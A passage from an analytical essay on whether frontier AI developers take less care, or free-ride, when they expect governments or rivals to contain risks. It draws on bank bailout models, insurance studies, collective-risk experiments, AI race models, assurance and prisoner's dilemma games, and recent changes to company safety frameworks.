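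As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are ten companies and one year in four is bad. A cautious company earns 5 billion dollars every year. A company that gambles earns 8 billion in a good year. In a bad year it loses 12 billion, or breaks even if the government rescues it. A rescue costs the public 50 billion however many companies it saves, and each company that fails without one costs the public 9 billion. The government will step in when six companies are in trouble, because their failure would cost 54 billion, but not when five are.

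| Other companies that gamble | Does a rescue come in a bad year if this company gambles too? | Average yearly profit from gambling (billion dollars) | Yearly profit from caution (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | No | 3 | 5 |
| 5 to 9 | Yes | 6 | 5 |

Each company does best to be careful if all the others are, and to gamble if all the others do, so both situations are stable. A company that held back while the others gambled would give up a billion dollars a year and get nothing in return. When all ten gamble, they gain 10 billion dollars a year between them, while the public pays 12.5 billion a year on average.

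If they fail, the companies also want to fail together. A company whose bad year came while the others were doing well would get no rescue, and would average 3 billion instead of 6. Farhi and Tirole proved that, for this reason, banks that can choose their risks will choose the same ones as other banks. Standard financial theory predicts that they will choose different risks, since an investment that does well when others do badly is especially valuable.

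Companies can become less careful when the danger is greater. If each failure cost the public 13 billion instead of 9, the government would step in for four companies, and gambling would be profitable as soon as three others were doing it. Farhi and Tirole reached a similar conclusion about banks, which may keep smaller reserves when they expect a crisis to hit a larger share of them, because they are surer of rescue. This reverses Pichai's "self-modulating" argument, because companies that foresee a stronger response have less reason to keep the risk down.

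The remedy in the model is to require every bank to hold enough in reserve before a crisis. The central bank then has no reason to intervene, and the only possible outcome is the one in which banks are careful. Breaking large banks into small ones would not help, because twenty small banks that gamble together need a rescue as much as ten large ones. If regulation is expensive, it should start with the banks the authorities would be most tempted to save.

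This is all theory, and Farhi and Tirole did not measure how much of the risk-taking before 2008 it explains. The mechanism also depends on the rescue leaving the companies better off, which may not be true for AI developers.

### Drivers, homeowners and insurers

Road safety research can test whether people take more risks when they feel safer. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out most of the benefit and shifted some of the deaths from people in cars to pedestrians. Later research has been less pessimistic. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav reported in 2003 that seat-belt laws had saved lives, and found no significant sign that drivers had become more reckless.

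Insurance seems to affect driving more than seat belts do. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a 2004 study by Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance. Unlike a seat belt, insurance shifts the loss to somebody else, so shifting a loss may reduce care more than feeling safe does. However, two studies of different laws cannot establish that.

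The United States government sells flood insurance and has struggled to set prices that match the risk. Drawing on research in Germany and the United States, Trout writes that this would probably lead insured homeowners to neglect their defences if it weren't for "quirks of human psychology". Anxious people are more likely to buy insurance against rare disasters, and overconfident people are more likely to go without. Insured homeowners may therefore be the more careful ones anyway. Those without insurance may be careless because they do not believe the flood will come, not because they expect someone to pay for the damage.

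Disaster relief can also make people less careful, even though they pay no premium and sign no contract. Economists call this "charity hazard". Governments have sometimes tried to limit it by replacing an unspoken promise with a formal scheme. Since the attacks of September 2001, the American government has agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism, but it charges them roughly flat rates, and only after an attack. Trout cites evidence that this scheme has produced more moral hazard among insurers than similar ones in other rich countries.

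People who calculate risks for a living may therefore respond to a government backstop more readily than homeowners do. AI developers resemble both groups. They employ people who can analyse risks in detail, but Trout notes that founders of technology companies tend to be unusually optimistic and overconfident.

### The prospect of a technical fix for climate change

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Its critics have long feared that the mere possibility of doing this, or of removing carbon dioxide from the air, would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Either way, people would be relying, as Pichai does, on a remedy that does not yet exist at the necessary scale.

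*Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* reports the largest test, a Facebook experiment with about 340,000 people. It examined whether messages about geoengineering or carbon removal made people more or less willing to support a large American environmental charity than ordinary messages about climate change did. For the most part, they made no difference, and with so many participants, a large effect would have been hard to miss. But supporting a charity online takes little effort, and the messages gave balanced information, whereas a company leader who voices faith in humanity is offering reassurance.

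*Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023) reports an experiment in which groups played a game that required cooperation to avert a shared loss. Cooperation sometimes increased when players could also deploy a risky technology to protect themselves. The paper describes the technology as a threat. People may try harder to avoid needing a rescue when the rescue itself is frightening.

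These experiments mostly concern ordinary people, who do not set oil companies' production. SRM360's *Facts and Myths*, a guide to solar geoengineering, warns instead that powerful actors could treat the technology as a reason to cut emissions more slowly. The results therefore offer mild reassurance that optimistic talk does not make the public complacent, but they are weak evidence about companies that profit from delay.

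An older climate proposal suggests that testing a remedy can prevent false confidence in it. Some scientists hoped to remove carbon dioxide by adding iron to the ocean to make plankton grow. Critics objected that even field trials would create moral hazard. *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, an opinion article in Issues in Science and Technology, says that more than a dozen trials raised doubts about whether the method worked, and that policymakers turned to more promising methods.

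### What carries over to AI developers

No study appears to have measured whether frontier AI developers take less care when they expect outside help. There are only arguments that they might. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that AI companies may take excessive risks if they think governments would find it too costly to let them fail. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, sets two conditions for charity hazard in the industry: the possible disasters must be large enough to force an emergency response, and the companies must be important enough for the government to prop them up. He thinks AI meets the first condition and increasingly meets the second.

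The banking evidence is the most rigorous, but German banks knew that their insurance funds would rescue them. The funds had money, rules for declaring a bank in distress and a long record that managers could consult. No comparable body is ready to rescue the world from dangerous AI.

A vague hope of rescue should influence a company's plans less than a guarantee does, which is a reason to expect a weaker effect than in banking. But a vague hope is also harder to correct, because an AI executive who overestimates humanity's response has no record to check, whereas a bank manager can look at how often the fund has paid out. In the earlier worked example, when the rescue was overestimated, people ended up worse off than with no rescue.

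A rescue may also hurt the company that made it necessary. A bailed-out bank stays in business, but a government alarmed by AI might fine a developer, seize its models or shut it down. Trout observes that the more we expect a regulatory backlash after an accident, the less we should expect charity hazard. In the example of the ten companies, suppose each company that gambled loses more than 4 billion dollars as a result of the rescue. Caution then pays better even if everyone else gambles, so the careless outcome is no longer stable.

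That protection depends on treating careful and careless companies differently. If the government halted all AI development, careful companies would lose money too, and only the extra amount that careless companies lost would deter carelessness. A halt that cost every company 20 billion dollars would leave gambling as attractive as before. The collective correction Pichai describes, in which humanity as a whole rises to the occasion, could easily hurt careful and careless companies equally.

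Even a company that expects to pay for an accident may rely on others to contain it. Trout looked briefly at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and suggested that the companies responsible received little charity in the end, but they had depended on the government's emergency services and funds. An AI developer would be doing the same if it left security agencies to track down a stolen model.

The prospect of sharing losses also doesn't necessarily make an industry regulate itself. Since 1975, American nuclear operators have had to help cover one another's losses from a major accident, but they would pay only after it happened. Trout writes that they set up an effective body to regulate themselves only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they also began paying premiums in advance. This fits the German finding that warnings did little, while fines and intervention in management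 had some effect.

Governments could make AI more like banking by promising to compensate victims of AI accidents, because developers would then have a specific rescuer with money, which they now lack. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises the concern that such schemes would leave companies with the profits while the public bore the losses. A compensation fund might still be worth having for the victims' sake.

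To detect moral hazard among AI developers, researchers would need an event that changed how much help the companies expected without changing how dangerous the models were or how hard rivals were competing, as the 2001 ruling did for German savings banks. If a government created or abolished a compensation fund or an emergency response team for unrelated reasons, researchers could compare how long companies tested their models before and after. But with so few frontier developers, even a large effect would be hard to distinguish from chance.

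## Free-riding on other people's caution

A developer can benefit from other people's caution without becoming less careful itself. If outside researchers discover how to keep very capable AI systems under control, every AI company gains, including those that did nothing to help. A company that benefits without contributing its share is free-riding. A critic can accuse a company of free-riding without proving that it has changed its behaviour, which is the hardest part of a moral hazard claim to establish.

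### When free-riding is unfair

In *Moral free riding*, the philosopher Garrett Cullity (1995) considers a town that trusts bus passengers to buy tickets. He asks what is wrong with riding without one, since the bus would have run anyway and the extra passenger may harm nobody. He answers that the fare-evader makes an exception of herself. The bus runs only because other passengers are willing to pay, and she claims a privilege that she relies on them to give up.

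Economists use "free-riding" more loosely, for any failure to pay for a shared benefit that is worth its price. Free-riding in that sense can be harmless or even admirable. A shop that benefits from a cartel's high prices but refuses to join the cartel treats nobody unfairly.

Philosophers have debated when people owe a contribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* traces the modern debate to H.L.A. Hart, who argued in 1955 that people who restrict their own freedom under common rules have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. In 1971 John Rawls limited the duty to just institutions, and to people who have voluntarily accepted the benefits or taken advantage of what the institution offers.

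In 1974, Robert Nozick objected to Hart's version, arguing that nobody can create a debt by forcing a benefit on someone. He imagined people who throw books into houses and then demand payment, and neighbours who set up a public address system and expect everyone to take a turn running it. An AI company could similarly object that it never asked academics to study its models or campaigners to demand new laws, and that it cannot avoid benefiting if they make the world safer.

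Hart's defenders reply with the example of a village that needs a fence against tigers. The fence protects everyone or no one, and it is worth far more to each villager than a day spent collecting wood. A villager who stays at home while the others build it seems to treat them unfairly, even though he never asked for a fence.

Cullity gives a similar example, in which everyone who fishes a lake except one man agrees to stop polluting it. The man protests that he is "simply going on" as he always has. Cullity considers him as unfair as the fare-evader. Both rely on other people's willingness to contribute and refuse to contribute themselves, and Cullity finds no reason why it should matter that only the fare-evader sought the benefit.

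On Cullity's account, refusing to contribute is unfair if three conditions hold:

- The person is better off with the scheme, after paying their share, than without it.
- People in general would not be worse off if they had to honour every similar demand.
- The refusal is not a legitimate moral protest against the scheme.

The condition about similar demands deals with cases like Nozick's. If elves mended people's shoes overnight and left them a bill, they could fairly refuse to pay, because trade would become chaotic if everyone owed money for services they had not ordered.

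A developer whose leader calls the risk "pretty high" would find it hard to deny that it benefits from a common effort to reduce that risk. Requiring every frontier developer to test its models thoroughly would not make people in general worse off. The developer's most likely defence is a moral objection to the effort. Fudenberg and Koh note some critics' warning that government action to slow AI could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. A company that stayed out for that reason would not be free-riding, but its objection would have to be sincere. Cullity thinks that even a gangster who keeps more than his cut can free-ride on his own gang's extortion racket, because he isn't keeping the money in protest at the racket's wickedness.

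Free-riding also requires someone else to contribute. If nobody does, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a group has a free-rider problem but no free riders, and no member can complain that another has treated them unfairly. When Pichai gave his interview in June 2025, no leading developer was publicly holding back the training of stronger models for everyone's sake, so he could not have been free-riding on such restraint. He could still have been free-riding on other people's research and campaigning.

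The polluting fisherman also shows how free-riding differs from moral hazard. He contributes nothing to the clean-up, but he would pollute just as much without it, so it hasn't made him less careful. A homeowner who pays every insurance premium but stops checking her smoke alarm because she is insured contributes her share and adds risk. A developer might both free-ride and add risk, by giving nothing towards public testing of AI models and cutting its own tests because the public testers exist.

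### What a developer can take from others

Safety research is the clearest example of a shared benefit, because once somebody publishes a method for detecting deception in a model, ten companies can use it as easily as one. Outside testers also help by reporting flaws that a developer missed. Campaigners may spend years winning a law that a cautious company wanted but left others to fight for.

Frontier developers add to this shared stock as well as draw on it. Google DeepMind, for example, employs safety researchers and publishes some of their work. Critics who accuse Google of free-riding must therefore argue that it contributes too little, which requires a standard for how much is enough.

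A company that exploits a rival's delay can destroy the safety benefit of that delay, which doesn't happen when it uses a rival's published safety method. Suppose one company holds back a powerful model for six months of extra testing, and another releases a similar model in the meantime. The public loses most of the protection the delay would have given, and the company that waited loses customers. After a 2023 letter called for a pause, Juvshik warned in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* that companies that stopped voluntarily would give the others a free ride, and concluded that only enforceable rules would work.

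Racing may also reduce the amount of safety research that the racers hope to use. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) relies on a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe only while its abilities stay within the range that developers know how to handle. Safety research extends that range, but much of it requires studying AI systems at a given level of ability, and researchers have less time at each level when developers move quickly to the next.

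### Whose caution determines safety

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that the incentive to free-ride depends on how individual efforts combine. He imagined a circular island where each resident builds a sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so whoever built it determines how safe everyone is. In another example, several missile batteries fire at a single incoming missile, and only the best shot matters. In the cases economists usually discuss, such as reducing air pollution, everyone's efforts add up.

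| Safety depends on | What people are tempted to do | Where it fits AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Contribute a little less than their share | Public pressure for regulation; risks from developers that are about equally careful |
| Best effort | Leave the work to whoever is best placed | Discovering a new safety method |
| Weakest effort | Do no more than the least careful person | Preventing any developer from releasing a catastrophic system |

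Discovering how to control an advanced model is a best-effort problem, in which one developer's success can be enough. Using the discovery is closer to a weakest-effort problem, because even an excellent safety method protects nobody from a company that leaves it out to save time.

The risk of an accident falls between the case where only developers' total effort matters and the case where only the weakest effort matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two careful developers each have a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe, a careless one has a 20% chance, and these chances are independent. The total risk is 21.6%. If both careful developers became perfectly safe, the total would fall only to 20%, but if the careless one halved its risk, the total would fall to 11.8%. If all three started at 10%, the same improvement by any one of them would reduce the total equally.

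Fudenberg and Koh's model is a weakest-effort case, because the danger depends only on how far the most advanced firm is ahead of safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. When several groups can each act alone, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to act first.

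If safety depends entirely on the weakest effort, a reckless developer isn't really free-riding, because a free rider enjoys a benefit that others produce, while the reckless developer prevents anyone from having it. Careful companies would then object that the reckless developer endangers them, which is worse than not doing its share.

### Waiting for somebody else to act

Sometimes one person's effort is enough, as when someone has to warn the public or be the first to report a dangerous test result. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. Everyone gains b if at least one person acts, and each person who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. Each person would rather act than have nobody act, but would prefer that someone else do it.

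If n people are alike and cannot agree on who should act, each may wait with some probability q and otherwise act. Someone who acts gets b − c for certain. Someone who waits gets b unless all the others wait too, which happens with probability q^(n − 1). In equilibrium the two options are worth the same, so q^(n − 1) = c/b. The chance that nobody acts is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n − 1)).

If acting costs a tenth of what the benefit is worth, the results are:

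| People who could act | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

Adding people makes failure more likely, because each relies more on the others, but the chance of failure never exceeds 10%. Higher stakes reduce that chance. If the burden of acting is only a hundredth of the benefit, the chance that nobody acts is 0.3% with five people and stays below 1% however many people there are.

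This partly supports Pichai's argument that a greater danger brings a stronger response. It also shows that two people who each know the other might fail to act do better than a crowd, so "all of humanity" is not the most reliable group to depend on. A government agency with a clear duty to respond may do better still, because everyone knows whose job it is. However, the model applies only where one volunteer is enough, such as when one person can raise the alarm about an AI model. It does not apply to slowing an industry, which one company cannot do by itself.

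### Whether danger brings people together

Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested something close to Pichai's premise in 2008. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes their experiment. They gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, members could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund to prevent climate change. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing the rest of their money, depending on the group.

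An equal share of the target was €20, which left each person with €20. At a 90% risk, someone who contributed nothing to a group that failed would keep only €4 on average, so it was worth reaching the target. At a 10% risk, the same person would keep €36 on average and had little reason to contribute.

Most groups failed, and even at a 90% risk only about half succeeded. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that higher risk increased contributions, but most groups narrowly missed the target. That is the worst way to fail, because the members had already given up much of their money. So danger did bring people together, as Pichai predicted, but often not quite enough to reach the target.

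#### Knowing where the danger begins

Later experiments suggest that people cooperate much better when they know exactly how much they must do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that a known threshold for catastrophe made cooperation "virtually assured". Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay undermined cooperation.

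*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014) measured how much uncertainty people could tolerate. Five hundred students played a game in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip anyone bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Some groups knew the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it lay within a range centred on 150, and a computer picked the number afterwards.

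The width of the range determines whether a member profits from cheating. Suppose a group has agreed to buy enough chips to be completely safe, and one member considers buying one expensive chip fewer. This saves €0.95, after subtracting the €0.05 the chip would have paid back. If the range is ten chips wide, it also adds a one-in-ten chance of losing €15, an average loss of €1.50, so the member should buy the chip. If the range is twenty chips wide, the average loss is only €0.75, so the member profits from cheating. Cheating becomes profitable when the range is wider than about 15.8 chips.

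| Threshold (chips) | Groups that were certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the narrowest range each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. Across the three wider ranges, only one of the thirty groups had any chance, and that chance was 7%. The size of the loss and the average threshold were the same throughout, so greater uncertainty alone made cooperation collapse.

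Other researchers have found the same pattern. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015), every group that knew the threshold succeeded, and groups generally did worse under uncertainty. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) repeated two of that experiment's conditions with groups of six in Australia. They judged every group against a threshold of $120. Of the groups that knew this figure, 90% reached it, compared with 30% of those told only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240.

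Hurlstone and colleagues also tested whether a warning halfway through the game could restore cooperation. When the warning narrowed the range to $84–156, 40% of groups reached $120, compared with 70% when it narrowed the range to $108–132. With only ten groups in each condition, the rise from 30% to 70% could be due to chance, although the narrower warning clearly increased contributions in the second half of the game. Only 20% of the groups that received it reached $132, the amount that guaranteed safety, at $22 a person.

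These results weaken the second premise of Pichai's argument, that visible risk aligns people. Developers who all put p(doom), the probability of catastrophe, at 20% could still disagree about which model would be the first one too dangerous to train. In the experiments, people needed to know where the danger began. Outside testing might help by narrowing the range of points where it could begin, but it would have to narrow that range considerably, and a company that kept worrying test results to itself would leave the range wider for everyone.

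The experiments do not settle how AI companies would behave. The players were mostly students with small sums at stake, and they could not punish cheats or pass laws. Frontier developers meet repeatedly and have far more to lose. The players also contributed more than purely selfish players would have, even under wide uncertainty. Communication seems to help too. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-binding pledges greatly improved a group's chances, because richer players could promise to make up for poorer ones.

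### From a simple race to a race in which rivals respond

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an influential early model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

In the model, each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

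Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is d × s × e/μ. The expected loss is d/n, the extra chance of a disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway. Every team chooses the safety level at which the gain equals the loss, s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

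If μ is 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Teams | Enmity | If nobody knows any team's capability | If everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

In these examples, more teams, more hostility and, surprisingly, more information all make the race more dangerous. When everyone can see the scores, a leader with a close rival must cut its precautions to stay ahead, whereas teams that see no scores cannot tell whether the race is close.

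Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms can respond to each other. By contrast, the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose a safety level once, so learning about a rival can only tempt them to lower it.

Even firms that can respond may be unable to start a slowdown alone. At intermediate levels of risk, both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model may prefer restraint, but a firm loses by slowing down if its rival never will. In one example, a leader that slows until such a rival catches up, and then resumes racing, earns about 1.5% less over time than one that races throughout. At higher levels of risk, a firm gains from even a brief slowdown, whatever its rival does. This supports Pichai's premise, at least for two firms that agree on how dangerous the technology is.

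The 2013 model also assumed that a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) dropped this assumption in a model of two countries that each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. It set the risk from racing at 15% and allowed the harm from losing control to exceed everything a country could gain by winning.

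The model has four possible results, depending on that cost and on how far ahead the leader is. Both countries may race, both may pause out of self-interest, or both may prefer to pause, but only if each trusts the other. In the fourth case, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the country behind exploits that caution by racing to overtake it. This may cause the catastrophe that the leader was trying to avoid.

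Roussel and colleagues argue that experts and the public are growing more concerned about AI, so a pause is becoming more likely to suit both countries. This is a more careful form of Pichai's argument. It requires the people in charge to believe that the danger is great, since a danger they don't perceive won't affect what they do.

#### How much of the race is free-riding

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate companies' wish to win from their tendency to leave danger to others. The model covers the period between AI that can automate the engineering of new AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies cross this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe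 would be 4.1%.

The companies race partly because each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, since the rest falls on its rivals. This is a free-rider problem, because each would benefit if the others slowed down but would be worse off if it slowed down alone. The companies also race to arrive first and win the largest share of the market. By Gan's average estimate, this contest accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, and the uncounted danger accounts for 35%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 44% and the uncounted danger for 56%.

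These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, and set the strength of the contest so that the companies would devote half their computing power to research on stronger models. The size of each share also depends on that choice. Still, the model gives a reason to doubt that free-riding is the main cause of the race, because companies that took full account of the danger to one another would still want to win.

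In the model, safety research is also a poor substitute for slowing down. A rule making every company devote 25% of its computing power to safety, five times the model's usual amount, would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. One company slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that makes all three slow down, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

### Five conditions for cooperation

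*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three researchers then at OpenAI, argued that many AI companies would like to be more careful but fear losing ground if they are careful alone. It identified five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate. The paper predates the commercial race to build chatbots, but recent models support most of these factors and make some more precise.

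| Factor | Meaning | What models from 2026 add |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Companies expect one another to cooperate | Restraint is harder when firms can hide new capabilities (Fudenberg and Koh) |
| Shared upside | All gain a lot if all cooperate | Both firms can prefer restraint and still end up racing (Fudenberg and Koh) |
| Low exposure | A company loses little if it cooperates and others do not | When one company slows, its rivals slow only part of the way (Gan) |
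| Low advantage | A company gains little by exploiting others' cooperation | A smaller prize for winning makes a mutual pause easier to sustain (Roussel and colleagues) |
| Shared downside | All lose a lot if nobody cooperates | A high enough cost can make pausing a matter of self-interest (Roussel and colleagues) |

Pichai's argument depends almost entirely on everyone sharing the downside. A higher p(doom) gives everyone more to lose, but it does not make companies trust one another or reduce the reward for getting ahead. In Tan's model, that reward can be enough to keep companies racing even when they expect racing to leave them worse off.

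Askell and colleagues acknowledged that the advantage of being first might be small. Companies that arrive later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and AI development may have no finish line. If so, a company would lose less by waiting. They also said they did not believe that companies care only about profit, and warned that treating companies as if they did can make it true.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019) suggests that companies correct mistaken beliefs about AI development, work together on research, allow more outside oversight and reward those that meet high safety standards. A company can begin most of this without waiting for the public to become frightened. Sharing research reduces what a rival gains by rushing, and outside oversight lets companies check whether others are as careful as they claim.

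## Promises to slow down if others do

Several leaders of frontier developers say they would slow down if their rivals did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters in July 2026 that pacing AI as models grow more capable is "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Semafor reported that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had suggested that no AI company could slow development without help from regulators.

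A company that promises to slow down if others do might be a free rider that wants its rivals to slow while it carries on. It might also sincerely want to slow down and fear only doing so alone. Game theorists distinguish between these two cases.

### Two games that look alike

Each cell in the tables below gives the company's payoff first and its rival's second. The first table shows a prisoner's dilemma.

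| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Company races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each company does better by racing, whether its rival slows down (5 instead of 4) or races (2 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would each get by slowing down together.

| Assurance game | Rival slows | Rival races |
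|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Company races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that a lone racer gets 3 instead of 5, perhaps because racing alone can still cause a catastrophe that destroys the racer too. Each company now does best to slow if the other slows and to race if the other races.

A company's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to slow down. If that probability is p, slowing yields 4p on average and racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so slowing is better when p is above two-thirds. If three rivals decide independently and all must slow, each must be more than about 87% likely to do so. A company that sincerely wants a slowdown may therefore still race because it doubts that its rivals will slow.

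Axios called the AI companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because any company that slows down alone risks defeat. But that risk isn't enough to make it a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company would also keep racing if it knew that everyone else had stopped.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, argues that AI development may be closer to an assurance game, which he calls a stag hunt. In his example, a country that rushes to build superintelligence has a 50% chance of causing extinction, and its competitor would have a 60% chance. A country that expects its competitor to rush has good reason to rush too, but if it expects the competitor to wait, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%.

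Whether that extra risk is worth taking depends on how much the country minds the other side winning. Suppose it values a world it leads at 100, a shared one at 75, one its competitor leads at 50 and extinction at 0. Waiting together is then worth 90% of 75, or 67.5, and rushing alone is worth 50, so it would wait if the other did. If it instead values a world its competitor leads at 0 and a shared one at 50, waiting together is worth only 45, less than rushing alone. The country is then in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the risks are the same.

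Carlsmith notes that some developers may fit neither game. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary would rush no matter what others did, and would not want an agreement that slowed everyone down.

### Why a promise proves little

A company gains in both games if its rival slows. If the company plans to race, it gets 5 instead of 2 in the prisoner's dilemma, and 3 instead of 2 in the assurance game. In either game, a company wants its rival to believe it will slow, so its promise reveals little about which game it thinks it is in.

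A rival's actions can reveal more about its willingness to slow down than its statements can. Suppose one company publicly stops a training run for a month and invites others to follow. A rival in an assurance game would do best to join in, while one in a prisoner's dilemma would do best to carry on. The company that goes first risks losing a month's progress, but it gets evidence about its rival that interviews couldn't provide.

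Support for a rule that binds every company is weak evidence of which game a company is in. Companies in both games prefer the 4 each they get if all slow down to the 2 each they get if all race, so both kinds should welcome the rule. Opposition is more informative, because it suggests that the company doubts the rule would work or would rather everyone raced.

A company that would keep racing even if others slowed down is planning to free-ride. One that races only because it doubts the others will slow down is not free-riding, since nobody is holding back yet. It can still be at fault if it does nothing to make itself easier to trust. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling in this kind of game, because if each side announces that the other will obviously race, both probably will.

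### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company would then apply. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the safety of frontier models "a global public good" and says that some safeguards would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

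When Google decides whether a model that could help someone build a weapon or mount a cyberattack is safe enough to release, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. Google reasons that releasing another model probably adds little risk if similar ones have few safeguards. It may also judge its protection against theft adequate if it matches that of comparable models.

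OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar clause with more conditions. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and assess whether it would meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the clause may not last.

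The argument about added risk is reasonable for a single release. If anyone can already get dangerous instructions from one model, a second model that gives the same instructions does less harm than the first did. But each company can cite the other's weak safeguards as a reason to keep its own weak, and if one company later fixes its model, people can still get the instructions from the other's.

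These clauses also work in the opposite direction from a promise to slow down if others do. They let Google and OpenAI be less careful when rivals are careless, but do not require them to respond to careful rivals by taking more care.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic once promised to pause even if its rivals did not. PC Gamer quoted the original wording of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, confirms that the promise covered both development and release. Anthropic later described the promise as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

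Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which the company says it cannot commit to on its own. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It gave up the promise in anticipation of this situation, which it conceded "has not yet arisen".

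In an announcement the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons:

- It was often unclear whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- Some safeguards were beyond any single company. A report by the research organisation RAND had found that protecting a model from the most capable states was "currently not possible".

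The announcement also provides a rare test of Pichai's forecast, because Anthropic had planned on it coming true. When the company wrote its first policy in 2023, it hoped that by the time models became very capable, "the world would clearly see the dangers" and governments would help impose safeguards. Two and a half years later, it reported that governments had moved slowly and that their involvement was not "happening organically as AI becomes more capable". This was one company's judgement, made before the alarms of that summer.

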